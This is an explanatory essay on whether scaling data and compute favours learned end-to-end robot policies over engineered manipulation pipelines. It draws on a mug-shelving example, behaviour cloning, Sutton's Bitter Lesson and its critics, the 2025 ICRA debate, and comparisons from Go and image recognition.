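# Whether scale of data and compute favours simple learned architectures over engineered systems in robotics

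## Engineered controllers and learned controllers

A robot controller is the program that turns sensor readings into motor commands. Engineers can write one using geometry, physics models and search algorithms; this is an engineered system. They can also train a neural network, on recordings of a task or by trial and error, until its outputs move the robot the way they want. A policy is any rule that maps observations to actions, and a single network that maps sensor readings directly to actions is an end-to-end policy. *LeRobot* (Cadene, Aliberts and colleagues, 2026), a paper on an open-source library for robot learning, attributes the early successes of robotics to engineered systems. It attributes much of the appeal of trained networks to the fact that they tend to perform better with more data and compute.

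One household task is enough to compare engineered and learned controllers. An arm with a two-fingered gripper and a camera has to take a mug from a table and set it upright on a shelf.

### Shelving a mug with an engineered pipeline

Tedrake's MIT lecture notes, *Robotic Manipulation* (2020), start with the geometry of moving a mug to a shelf. They first assume a perfect sensor that reports the mug's pose, meaning its position and orientation. The programmer specifies the mug's final pose, a grasp pose for the gripper relative to the mug, and a "pregrasp" pose slightly above that, so that the fingers don't hit the mug on the way in. The program then runs a fixed sequence: go to the pregrasp pose, descend, close the gripper, carry the mug to the shelf, open the gripper, and retreat. The calculations assume that the mug stays still in the world while the gripper is open, and stays still relative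 to the gripper once the fingers have closed.

A real robot has to work out an object's pose from its sensors. Old demonstration notes on the ROS Wiki, which documents a widely used open-source robotics framework, describe a robot that did this with almost no learning. Its software grouped 3D points into clusters, fitted stored object models to them, and fetched grasps for the known objects from a database. People had to supply the models, the fitting rule and the grasps.

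Specifying a target pose works for mugs that somebody has modelled. But if the programmer sets that pose using a reference mug, a larger mug in the same pose would have to sink through the table. *kPAM* (Manuelli, Gao and colleagues, 2019) instead describes the mug by two points, the centre of its base and the centre of its top. One trained network marks which pixels belong to the mug, and a second locates the two points in 3D. An optimiser then finds the rigid motion that brings the base point to the target and makes the line between the points vertical. A person chose the points and wrote the constraint and the cost function. People also labelled the training images, though this took under four hours for all 117 scenes in the project.

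The arm accepts commands as joint angles, so the next step is inverse kinematics, which solves for the angles that put the gripper where it should be. Lecture slides from the University of Washington (2025) describe the usual order. The software generates candidate grasps, solves for joint angles, discards solutions that would cause a collision, and searches for a path to one that remains. The search often uses a rapidly exploring random tree, which grows random branches through the space of joint angles until one reaches the goal. According to the slides, the pipeline often fails in clutter because it chooses one grasp before looking for a path. Engineers choose how to score grasps, model obstacles and smooth the path.

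In the last step, tracking, a low-level controller compares the measured joint angles with the planned ones many times a second and drives the motors in proportion to the difference and to its rate of change. This is called proportional-derivative (PD) control, and someone has to tune its two gains.

Manuelli and colleagues tested their pipeline on 40 mugs that were not in the training data. The robot put the mug on the shelf within 5 cm of the target in all but two trials. In one of the two, a child's mug lay on its side with the handle hidden, the second network mixed up top and bottom, and the robot shelved the mug upside down. The researchers could trace that failure to a particular part of the pipeline, which is an advantage of building a system in parts. Most of the smaller placement errors occurred because the closing fingers nudged the mug and the wrist-mounted camera could not image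 it again afterwards.

The nudged mug illustrates open-loop execution, in which a robot carries out a precomputed sequence of commands without consulting its sensors. In closed-loop execution, each command depends on a fresh sensor reading. The pipeline combines the two, because the PD controller closes the loop on the joint angles but the robot observes the mug only once, at the start.

### Shelving a mug with one network

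An end-to-end policy maps sensor readings directly to motion commands, without explicitly representing the mug's pose, the grasp or the path. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), from the Toyota Research Institute, describes a typical one. It takes camera images, joint readings and a written instruction, and outputs motion commands as 20 numbers for each of the next 16 timesteps. The policy in *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) takes images from one fixed camera and one on the wrist, and outputs joint velocities 15 times a second. It is a vision-language-action model, meaning that its makers pretrained the network on images and text before training it on robot data.

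The training data usually come from teleoperation, in which a person steers the arm through the task while a computer records the camera images, joint states and commands. Potter (2026) explains in *How to Train Your Robot* that this is expensive because every recording ties up a robot and a person, and only a fraction of the recordings turn out to be useful. A narrow task can still require few recordings. In *Teleopit* (2026), an operator steered a humanoid robot through putting a bottle in a box 100 times and succeeded 96 times. Two networks trained on those 96 recordings then did the task alone, without anyone having to program a description of the bottle. One succeeded in 18 of 20 trials and the other in 19 of 20. The trials used the same setup as the recordings, and there were too few to measure reliability precisely, since 18 successes in 20 are compatible with a true success rate anywhere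 from about 68% to 99%.

People who build a learned controller still place the cameras, pick the action format and network shape, and choose which recordings to keep, but they can no longer point to the faulty part when it fails. In one test in *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies*, the network went to a nearer cup than the one the researchers wanted and knocked it over. Steering the same network towards a target, such as a cup selected by a click, raised its pick-and-place score from 37% to 82% without changing its weights. The network could evidently do much of the motion but often went to the wrong place, and it took a separate research project to find that out.

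### Two ways to train the network

Behaviour cloning treats the recordings as a prediction exercise. In the form that Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, give for the simplest case, with the sign turned round to make it a loss, training looks for

$$\min_\theta \; -\sum_{(o,a)\in D} \log \pi_\theta(a \mid o)$$

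where *D* is the set of recorded pairs of observation *o* and action *a*, and π_θ(*a*|*o*) is the probability that a network with parameters θ gives to the action the human took. The loss falls as the network puts more probability on what the human did.

A simpler version trains the network to output one action and penalises its squared distance from the human's. Stanford's *Imitation Learning* (2026), a course lecture, warns against this where demonstrators differ. If half of them carry the mug to the left of a bowl and half to the right, the action with the least squared error is the average, which goes into the bowl. Many current policies therefore use diffusion, which starts from random numbers and gradually refines them into one plausible sequence of actions. *Diffusion Policy* (2023) reports 90% success over 20 trials at flipping a mug and turning its handle to the left, a task an older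 kind of network failed every time.

Reinforcement learning needs no recordings. The robot, or a simulated copy of it, tries things, and training looks for the policy π that collects the most reward:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^T r_T \,\big]$$

Here 𝔼_π is the average over many attempts under the policy, *r*_t is the reward at step *t*, *T* is the last step, and γ is a number, usually just below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. For the mug, the reward could be 1 when it stands on the shelf and 0 otherwise. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), by roboticists at Google, treats a problem as one for reinforcement learning when there is no known model of how actions change the world. When there is such a model and the sensors can recover the state, a planner can search the model for good actions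 instead.

Manuelli and colleagues object that this moves the engineering elsewhere, because someone has to write a reward that recognises "upright on the shelf" for every mug. That is the same problem of varied shapes that they solved with their two points. This objection is now somewhat weaker. Cadene and colleagues cite work in which a trained classifier supplies the reward and a person steps in during training. This still requires human input, but much less of it is design work. In the cited work, robots achieved near-perfect success on difficult manipulation tasks after one or two hours of real-world practice.

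### Why small errors compound

In behaviour cloning, one error can lead to worse ones because each action affects the policy's next input. If a cloned policy moves the gripper a centimetre too far left, its next input may be a view that appears in none of the recordings, and its next action is then likely to be worse. Ordinary prediction does not have this weakness, since an image classifier that mislabels one photograph does not change which photograph it receives next.

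*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) derives the expected loss from compounding errors for a policy that errs with probability ε at each of *H* steps and never recovers from its first error. The first error falls on step *t* with probability ε(1−ε)^(t−1) and spoils the remaining *H*−*t*+1 steps. Summed over *t*, the expected loss is at most on the order of *H*²ε and can never exceed *H*. With an error rate of one in a thousand, a 100-step task, which takes under seven seconds at 15 commands a second, has an expected loss of about 4.9 steps, compared with 0.1 if each error spoiled only its own step. At 200 steps, the expected loss is about 19.

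Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proposed the standard remedy, DAgger (dataset aggregation), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. The trained policy runs, an expert gives the right action for each state it reached, and the network trains again with those pairs added to its data. After enough rounds, the extra loss grows only as *uT*ε, where *T* is the length of the task and *u* is the most loss that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the policy only nudges a mug, *u* is small, but if it pushes the mug off the table, *u* is the whole rest of the task and the improvement disappears.

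Errors may grow faster in robots than this arithmetic implies. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) starts from a proof that errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task when states and actions are continuous quantities, such as positions and velocities. In discrete settings such as language modelling, the growth is polynomial at most. The proof concerns worst cases and doesn't predict what a given robot arm will do, but it is a reason to be careful about applying expectations from text to robots.

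Most cloned policies now use action chunking, in which the network predicts a run of actions from one observation and the robot executes some or all of them before taking another observation. Lazzati and colleagues measured the effect on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. On its suite of 90 tasks, success rose from 68.9% with one action at a time to 89.2% with chunks. On a suite of ten tasks, it rose from 19.8% to 88.7%.

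So the learned policy does better when it runs partly open-loop, which is surprising because open-loop execution caused problems for the engineered pipeline. Lazzati and colleagues tested the usual explanation, that fewer decisions leave fewer chances to drift, using a policy that chose a new action at every step but from an observation several steps old. It scored 94.0% on the 90 tasks, so fewer decisions can't explain its performance. They argue instead that an older observation comes from a state closer to the demonstrations, and that it helps the network reproduce human habits such as pausing before pulling a drawer. On a harder task, hanging up a tool, this policy reached only 51.6%, against 75.2% with chunking, so older observations don't fully explain the benefit of chunking. They suggest that chunking also helps by averaging over many slightly different predictors.

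### Most systems are somewhere in between

Few working robots use a purely engineered or purely learned controller. In the modular mug pipeline of Manuelli and colleagues, people chose the parts and the interfaces between them, but two of the parts are trained networks. This mixture is to be expected, since deep learning reached robot perception first. Tedrake credits deep learning with removing some of the most daunting obstacles to manipulation outside laboratories and factories, but in the same preface describes learned control as "still far from a technology".

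Most learned policies still rely on an engineered controller, because they output positions or velocities that a conventional controller turns into motor currents. Zhang and colleagues show that this controller also limits the effect of policy errors. When a policy commands a position, the PD loop pulls the gripper towards it, so a slightly wrong command leaves the gripper slightly off instead of starting a growing deviation. Their guarantee for action chunking depends on this kind of stability. The controller's tuning matters too. *Bridging Handheld and Teleoperated Supervision for Contact-Rich Manipulation via State-Gated Experts* (2026) reports that lowering the controller's stiffness cut success from 44% to 24% with the same trained policy.

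Some systems switch between learned and engineered controllers. In *Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2025), a robot has to open a drawer, place a mug upright inside and shut the drawer. A learned policy handles approaching and grasping, and also signals when to start a hand-written routine for carrying the mug. In trials where the robot grasped the mug, it completed the task 69% of the time with the routine and 41% without it.

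When people say that simple learned methods will win, "simple" therefore has to mean having few hand-designed parts, not being small. The first end-to-end policy that worked from camera images had 92,000 parameters, according to slides from the University of Washington. Cadene and colleagues list 52 million for ACT, one of the two networks in the bottle experiment, and 3.5 billion for π0, a general-purpose policy. By contrast, the mug pipeline defines "upright on the shelf" with a two-line rule that a person had to devise.

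### The question

In May 2025 the main robotics conference, ICRA, closed with a formal debate on whether data will solve robotics and automation. Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues (2025) published the debate that August as *Data will solve robotics and automation*, and MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* summarises the speeches. Daniela Rus argued that physics gives clean models for controlled settings, but that their assumptions fail outside them. Tedrake spoke on the side of data, although his lecture notes rate the best model-based control far above learned control for guaranteed performance. He reported that as the demonstration data grew, robots had begun to recover from mistakes on their own, a behaviour engineers used to program by hand. Aude Billard answered that robot data are scarce and tasks endlessly varied, so scaling without structure will produce brittle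 systems. Leslie Kaelbling worried about systems "that work, until they suddenly don't". Tedrake concluded that robots will probably need both data and models, and that which of them leads, and when, is unsettled.

The motion as worded is too vague to settle. A version that evidence can bear on would ask which end of the spectrum performs better as data and compute grow, on what tasks, and by when. Rich Sutton's essay on general methods gives the best-known argument for the learned end. But engineered and modular systems also gain from data and compute, because their perception networks improve and their planners can search longer. Showing that learned policies improve with scale therefore proves little by itself. The comparison depends on whether they overtake engineered systems, and on how much data and compute that takes. If an end-to-end policy overtakes the mug pipeline only after a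 hundred thousand hours of teleoperation, the learned approach wins eventually, but anyone who needs mugs on shelves this year should build the pipeline. The comparison also needs a measure of performance, because a policy that succeeds nine times in ten on any mug in any kitchen and a pipeline that succeeds 999 times in a thousand on one shelf are good for different jobs.

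## The argument that general methods overtake engineered ones

Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, made this argument in *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a two-page essay that doesn't mention robots. He draws on 70 years of AI research, with examples from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, he writes, researchers improved their programs for a while by building in what they knew about the subject, but cruder methods with far more computation then beat them. In the 1970s, for example, some entrants in a speech recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency, encoded knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. They lost to statistical models that contained less of this knowledge and did much more calculation. Deep networks later used even less human knowledge and even more computation.

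His argument comes down to three premises:

1. The cost of a unit of computation keeps falling exponentially, so that far more of it becomes available within slightly more than the length of a typical research project.
2. Search and learning can turn extra computation into better performance, and they seem to be able to do so without limit.
3. Knowledge that researchers build into a system helps at first, but the benefit levels off, and eventually the knowledge gets in the way.

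If all three hold, a system built on search and learning will eventually overtake one built on expertise. Sutton bases the third premise on history and explains it partly by how researchers work. He writes that a team could in principle combine knowledge with computation. But working on one takes time away from the other, researchers become attached to their approach, and hand-built knowledge tends to complicate a system in ways that make it harder to scale.

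### How well the premises hold

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019), disputing the first premise. He wrote that some computer architects saw the doubling time for computation on a single chip stretching from one year to twenty. But Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown by about 49% a year (90% confidence interval: 36% to 66%). At that rate, a dollar buys over 50 times as much computation after a decade. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, after inflation, and delivers roughly 200 times the performance.

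Brooks also worried about power consumption. Cheaper chips don't solve this problem, because a small battery-powered robot can run only as much computation as its battery can power. He estimated that the computers in a self-driving car use about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain.

The second premise covers more than neural networks. Search is one of Sutton's two general methods, and his first example is Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 with little use of learning. The mug pipeline also uses search, to find a path for the arm. An engineered robot system that plans by searching a physics model therefore already uses one of the two methods he recommends. If his argument counts against such a system, it is because of the parts that people wrote, such as the physics model and the cost function.

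Deep Blue complicates the third premise, though. It examined about 200 million positions a second, so it was certainly a success for computation, but it also relied on a lot of chess knowledge. Michael Nielsen, who describes himself as an interested outsider to the field, points out in his notes on the essay that Deep Blue judged positions using about 8,000 features, many of which came from expert knowledge. One gave a rook about half the usual credit for a column blocked by a pawn if that pawn might capture an enemy pawn. Deep Blue's builders considered that feature critical in the second game of the match.

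Nielsen accepts that AlphaZero later taught itself chess from the rules alone. He guesses, though he admits he has no evidence, that Deep Blue would have trounced the same approach in 1997. Sutton says that general methods win "ultimately", which could mean five years or a hundred, so an engineer who has to choose a method for the next five years learns very little from his claim.

Nielsen also reports a remark by Danilo Rezende of DeepMind that is more useful for robotics. Rezende thinks the lesson applies mostly where people's knowledge of a domain is weak or hard to express mathematically. Robotics includes some problems like this and others that are well understood. The equations for a rigid arm moving through empty space are old and accurate, but according to MIT CSAIL, Daniela Rus gave folding laundry as an example of a task that first-principles models cannot capture at all. If Rezende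 is right, learned systems should overtake engineered ones much sooner at folding shirts than at moving an arm from one known position to another.

### From computation to data

Sutton's premises are about computation, and he mentions training sets only in passing, when he discusses speech. People who apply his lesson to robots usually take it to be about data as well. For example, in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, Goldberg (2025) credits Sutton with observing that data and end-to-end models have surpassed analytic work in AI.

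That is closer to what the writer Gwern Branwen called the scaling hypothesis in 2020. Potter summarises it as the view that recent progress in AI has come from increasing model size, dataset size and computation together. Anna Rogers (2026) asks in lecture slides on language models why scaling requires both computation and data if computation is the solution.

In board games, cheaper computation also means more data, because a program can generate games by playing against itself. Language researchers could put off the problem of collecting data for as long as the internet held text they hadn't used. But a company that trains robots by teleoperation needs at least an hour of somebody's time for every hour of data, and that time doesn't get cheaper when chips do. For robots, the argument therefore needs a fourth premise, that either robot data will become cheap too or computation can substitute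 for it.

In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 interview, Sutton said that the lesson is to focus on methods that scale with computation. When one of the hosts added, "Rather than scaling with data," Sutton changed this to "Rather than scaling with human input."

### A model of the crossover point

Suppose that the data does arrive. How much of it would a learned system need to overtake an engineered one? In a simple model, a learned system trained on *D* hours of data fails at the rate

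$$f(D) = A\,D^{-a} + E$$

Here *A* is the part of the failure rate that more data can remove, measured after one hour of data. The exponent *a* sets how quickly that part shrinks, and *E* is a floor that no amount of data gets below. The engineered system fails at a fixed rate *b*. Setting the two rates equal and solving for *D* gives the crossover point:

$$D^* = \left(\frac{A}{b-E}\right)^{1/a}$$

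This example uses hypothetical values of *A* = 1, *a* = 0.25 and *E* = 0. If the engineered system fails 10% of the time, *D*\* is (1/0.1)⁴, or 10,000 hours, which five people working 2,000 hours a year could record in a year. If it fails 1% of the time, *D*\* is (1/0.01)⁴, or 100 million hours, which would take 50,000 people a year. With this exponent, halving the failure rate takes 16 times as much data.

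The result is extremely sensitive to the exponent. With *a* = 0.5, the learned system would overtake the 1% system after 10,000 hours instead of 100 million. If the floor *E* is 0.5%, the 100 million hours become 1.6 billion, and if *E* is 1% or more, the learned system never overtakes. Researchers have begun to measure such curves for robot arms, but an exponent from one task may not hold for another.

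The model simplifies a lot. It treats all hours of recordings as equal, although ten hours in ten kitchens probably teach a network more than ten hours in one. It also covers only one task. A network can benefit from recordings of other tasks, whereas engineers have to redo much of their work for each new one, so the model underestimates learned systems when there are many tasks. It also counts setting a mug down crookedly and smashing it on the floor as the same failure.

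The most serious omission in this argument is that engineered systems also improve. Suppose that the learned system fails 10% of the time and the engineered system 1%, and that the learned system's data doubles every year, which cuts its failure rate by about 16% a year. It then reaches 1% after about 13 years. If the engineers cut their own system's failure rate by 10% a year, the learned system takes about 34 years to catch up, and if they cut it by 16% a year, it never does.

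*Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (2025) describes a similar case in computer chess. Leela, a learned program, started with only the rules and played an enormous number of games until it was the best in the world. The team behind Stockfish, a conventional search program, then trained a network hundreds of times smaller than Leela's largest and put it inside their search. Stockfish, which can run on a phone, beat Leela. The older, engineered program won after its developers borrowed the part of the new method they needed, though Sutton could reasonably count this as a win for search and learning.

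Engineered systems may also start to benefit more directly from computation. Lorica (2026), in *I changed my mind about world models*, asks what would happen if AI automated more of the engineering. At present, engineers must assemble perception, grasping, motion planning and error recovery for each new application. This work has been hard to scale because experts are few and have limited time. If AI can do it, more computation will produce more engineering, and there is less reason to expect engineered systems to plateau.

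In the interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), Dwarkesh Patel put a more extreme version of this to Sutton, asking whether hand-crafted solutions might make sense again once there are millions of AI researchers. Sutton doubted that the scenario was coherent. But he also called the lesson an empirical observation about 70 years of history and said it need not apply to the next 70.

### Where the human work goes

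Brooks's main objection is that learning methods still rely on human design, but in a different part of the system. His example is the convolutional network, then the standard tool for recognising images. People designed it to treat an object the same way wherever it appears in the picture. He argues that making a network learn this from examples would increase the computation needed for training by many orders of magnitude.

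People also choose the architecture and the training procedure, and they put knowledge into the labels. The network may never learn what they leave out. Brooks mentions a driving network that mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. He says no human would do that, because people know that stop signs are red and can recognise red under different lighting. He concludes that researchers should compare methods by the total resources they use, including human ingenuity and energy.

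Sutton's essay already concedes part of this, since it allows that modern vision networks keep convolution and certain invariances. He could also reply that some human work is much more reusable than other work. People had to invent convolution only once, and it has served a huge number of applications, whereas a rule about the top and bottom of a mug helps with little besides mugs. If the work is spread over enough tasks, a general design can easily take fewer resources by Brooks's own standard.

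His objection is stronger for robot data. Every recording of somebody shelving a mug contains that person's decisions about where to grip it and how fast to lower it, and a new task usually requires new recordings. Comparing the total human effort behind a policy trained this way and an engineered system therefore means comparing hours of teleoperation with hours of engineering, and the engineers may well need fewer hours for one kind of mug and one shelf.

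### Sutton's doubts about imitation

Sutton has come to a similar view of human data, though for different reasons. When Patel asked him about large language models, he said that they clearly use massive computation but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models, which would make them another example of the knowledge-heavy approach losing. Behaviour cloning from teleoperation has the same weakness, because it depends on people at every step. Roboticists who cite *The Bitter Lesson* to justify collecting more demonstrations are drawing a conclusion that Sutton does not share.

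Patel replied that imitation could be a good starting point for learning from experience, because a model that has already learned reasonable ways to approach a problem gets some answers right, and reinforcement learning can build on those successes. Sutton agreed that starting from human knowledge doesn't have to be bad, but said that in practice it has always turned out badly. He speculated that this is because people get locked into the human-knowledge approach.

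Language models now look like a counterexample to "always", since starting from human text evidently didn't stop developers from moving on to trial and error. Kyle Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* (2026), writes that most of the computation for training language models now goes into reinforcement learning, which developers apply after a model has learned to imitate text. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, describes great progress over the past year in programming, mathematics and cybersecurity.

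This may not carry over to robots. Sutton told Patel that mathematics is different because a program can compute the consequences of each step, while the consequences of acting in the physical world have to be learned. Lee finds that AI has had surprisingly modest effects outside those few fields, which fits this distinction.

Sutton also told Sequoia Capital that no animal learns from examples of correct actions, because nobody can show it how its muscles should twitch. This seems a weak argument against imitation in robots, because teleoperation supplies what the animal lacks, a record of the right command for each motor. The comparison suggests that a robot could learn without demonstrations, but it doesn't show that demonstrations are a bad way to start.

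### The ICRA debate

*Will Data Solve Robotics?* (2025), a robotics researcher's notes on the recording of the 2025 ICRA debate, reports that each speaker had three minutes to defend an assigned side before moving gradually towards a personal opinion. Animesh Garg, Rus and Tedrake argued that data will solve robotics, while Aude Billard, Leslie Kaelbling and Frank Park argued that it won't. Ken Goldberg moderated. All six speakers ended up somewhere in the middle, so they disagreed less than the format suggested.

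Garg argued that robotics is a collection of communities with separate methods, and that data gives them a common foundation for the first time in many years. He also said that for complex tasks, researchers have to do a lot of empirical work before they can do science again. Rus and Tedrake argued that roboticists needn't wait for a theory of manipulation before building robots that work, since people built sailing ships and combustion engines long before they understood the principles behind them.

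Rus argued for data but said that transformers, the networks behind today's language models, are unsuitable for robots. She preferred state-space models, which carry information forward from one moment to the next and, in her view, need less data and energy.

Park objected to the energy, water and tedious data collection that the data-driven approach requires. He added that a system, such as a self-driving car, can handle more than 99% of cases and still fail catastrophically in the rest. In the crossover model, Park was describing tasks that require a very small *b*, where a learned system needs the most data. Billard argued that scaling is wasteful because new information matters, not sheer quantity. That is a good reason to distrust any forecast based only on hours of data, including the one above. Kaelbling treated intelligence as a combination of priors and data and asked what the right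 trade-off is. She expected robotics to be "way harder" than language.

An audience member's question about synthetic data exposed a problem with the motion. Synthetic data comes from a model, typically a simulator that engineers built, so if a policy trained in simulation succeeds, both sides can cite it as evidence.

Goldberg himself expects learned models to surpass engineering eventually. He estimates that robots are about 100,000 years short of the data they would need, so for the next few years he would combine the two approaches. *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, a response to the debate by a roboticist who used to favour planning and modular methods, supports the case for data more firmly, but also qualifies it with "eventually". Its author expects future systems to keep separate modules that are increasingly shaped by training. He or she also expects teleoperation to run out as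 a source of data, after which robots would have to improve by collecting their own.

### Vedder's missing piece

Vedder is more confident about the path. He thinks robot learning is following language models, whose history he divides into three stages. Until about 2023, developers trained ever larger models to predict text from the web. They then selected the text more carefully and paid people to write expert examples. Since 2024 they have added reinforcement learning.

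He places robot learning between the first two stages, with the important difference that its researchers are "science rich and data poor". They already know from language models how much scale and data quality matter, but they have no equivalent of the internet to start from.

He thinks reinforcement learning is still missing. Policies trained by imitation are not reliable enough, and he considers it untenable for people to correct the robot's mistakes on every new task, as DAgger requires. He proposes "real to sim to real", which means copying a real situation into a conventional physics simulator, training the policy there by trial and error, and transferring it back to the physical robot. If this works, computation can produce much of the experience that people now have to record, which supplies the missing fourth premise.

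Training in simulation has so far worked better for walking than for manipulation. Lee describes how the company Figure gathered years' worth of simulated walking data in a few hours, then ran the trained model on a real robot with no adjustments. He adds that this strategy works less well for many other tasks. Goldberg explains that manipulation is difficult because friction and contact depend on tiny surface features that are extremely hard to measure, and an error of less than a millimetre can decide whether a robot carries a glass of water or drops it.

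Some companies are trying to close the gap between a compelling demonstration and reliable operation, which World Labs still describes as a major barrier. In July 2026, World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* announced that SceniX, a robotics and simulation company, had joined World Labs. SceniX has been building software that turns one physical task into many simulated versions for training and testing.

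Sutton's recent remarks count against Vedder's plan, even though Vedder presents it as an application of the bitter lesson. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that synthetic data is "a big mistake" and that any simulation is microscopic compared with the world. He gave friction and wear in a robot's motors as examples of what a simulation would miss. A host objected that newer self-driving companies train mostly in simulation and have done well with it. Khurram Javed, who co-founded Oak Lab with Sutton, asked how many engineers had worked on the simulator and how often they had fixed it. He would rather the robot learned its own simulator from experience, so that the robot could correct it.

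Javed's point is good, but it doesn't settle whether Vedder's plan will work. Like convolution, a simulator is human work that can serve many tasks, so it could be worth building even if engineers have to keep repairing it. The plan is less likely to work if each new object or material needs its own repairs, because the engineers would then be back to working task by task.

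## Evidence from Go, image recognition and 3D reconstruction

Javed's worry that engineers must keep repairing a simulator doesn't apply to Go, because a short program reproduces the game's rules exactly. Image recognition and 3D reconstruction have no such simulator, but researchers in both fields have also compared the performance of methods with little built-in knowledge and methods with more. The three cases differ in what researchers removed, what replaced it and where the data came from.

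### Go

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes how it worked. One network proposed moves. DeepMind had trained it to predict the moves of human experts and then improved it by reinforcement learning. A second network estimated who would win from a given position. A tree search used both networks to look ahead through promising moves and replies, spending most of its time on the branches that turned out well.

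Their next program, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. A single network started from random weights and played against itself, with a search of 1,600 simulated continuations before every move. Training then minimised

$$(z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where *v* is the network's prediction of the result, *z* is the actual result (+1 or −1), **p** is the network's probabilities for each move, and **π** is the probabilities that the search arrived at. The last term keeps the weights θ small. A search usually finds better moves than the network proposes on its own, so the network always had a slightly stronger player to copy, and each improvement made the next search stronger too.

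After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. That score overstates the harm done by human knowledge, because DeepMind had also improved the design of the network. In a separate test, a newer type of convolutional network added over 600 points on the Elo rating scale, and merging the two networks into one added roughly 600 more. A lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. A later match against AlphaGo Master is better evidence, because Master had the same algorithm and architecture as AlphaGo Zero but also used human games and hand-crafted features. A larger AlphaGo Zero beat Master 89–11 after 40 days of training.

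DeepMind also trained a network of the same design purely to imitate human players. The imitation network was stronger at first, but the self-taught player overtook it within 24 hours, despite being worse at predicting human moves. Silver and colleagues warn that expert data can limit how well a system performs, which is also a concern for behaviour cloning in robots.

The system overtook the imitator in only a day because it could generate games so quickly. The three-day run produced 4.9 million games, or about 19 a second. A robot arm that tried to shelve a mug once a minute, day and night, would need more than nine years to make as many attempts.

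AlphaGo Zero still used search. Its final network had a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, the latter slightly below the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015. The network alone is Go's closest equivalent to an end-to-end policy, so Go is weak evidence for removing planning from robots.

AlphaGo Zero still needed the rules of Go, both to generate games and to look ahead. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, a program that looks ahead without the rules. MuZero turns the board into a list of numbers called a hidden state, which doesn't have to resemble a board. One trained network takes a hidden state and a possible move and produces the next hidden state. Another predicts good moves and the likely winner from a hidden state. During the search, this learned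 model replaces the rules for how a move changes the position, which moves are legal, and when the game is over.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go, although AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, is given the rules. MuZero's learned model also continued to work well in searches of ten seconds per move, about 100 times as long as those in training. But MuZero still relied on the real game for all of its experience, for the list of legal moves at the start of each search and for the result of each game.

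MuZero set a new record on 57 Atari video games, where the input is a screen image, but longer searches helped much less than in Go and stopped helping at about 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the learned model was less accurate for Atari than for Go. Robots with cameras are probably more like Atari than Go in this respect. Setting the record took 20 billion frames per game, more than ten years of play at normal speed. A version restricted to 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play, had a median score roughly a third as high.

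### Image recognition

Sutton recalls that early computer vision programs searched for edges or for "generalized cylinders", simple solid shapes that were supposed to make up objects. Convolutional networks instead learned their own features from labelled pictures. But people still built into every layer the indifference to position that Brooks described and the assumption that nearby pixels are most relevant to each other.

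The Vision Transformer, introduced by Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, removed most of the remaining built-in assumptions about images. It cuts a picture into small squares and feeds them to a transformer as if they were words in a sentence. Even the first layer can combine information from any two squares, and the network starts training with no information about which squares are neighbours.

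Google researchers compared the Vision Transformer with ResNets, a standard family of convolutional networks. When they trained both on ImageNet, a set of 1.3 million labelled pictures, the transformer performed worse. They also trained both on random subsets of JFT-300M, an internal Google collection of 303 million labelled pictures. A small Vision Transformer performed much worse than a ResNet requiring similar computation when both were trained on 9 million pictures, but better when they were trained on 90 million or more. A larger pair of models showed the same reversal.

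The measured crossover point lies between 9 and 90 million pictures, and its exact position depends on the training recipe. The researchers deliberately added no extra safeguards against memorising the smaller subsets. If they had, the transformer would probably have caught up with fewer pictures. In the crossover model the rival has a fixed failure rate, whereas here both networks improved with data but the ResNets levelled off earlier.

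Past the crossover, transformers were only slightly more accurate than ResNets. On ImageNet, a Vision Transformer trained on all of JFT-300M scored 87.76%, against 87.54% for the best ResNet trained on the same images. The difference in computation was larger, with transformers needing about a quarter to a half as much as ResNets to reach the same performance in a controlled comparison.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues also tried hybrids, in which a convolutional network processes the picture before the transformer does. These were slightly better than pure transformers when computation was limited, but the difference vanished for larger models. So the old assumption stopped helping the hybrids as they grew, but it did not hurt their performance, as Sutton's third premise would predict it should.

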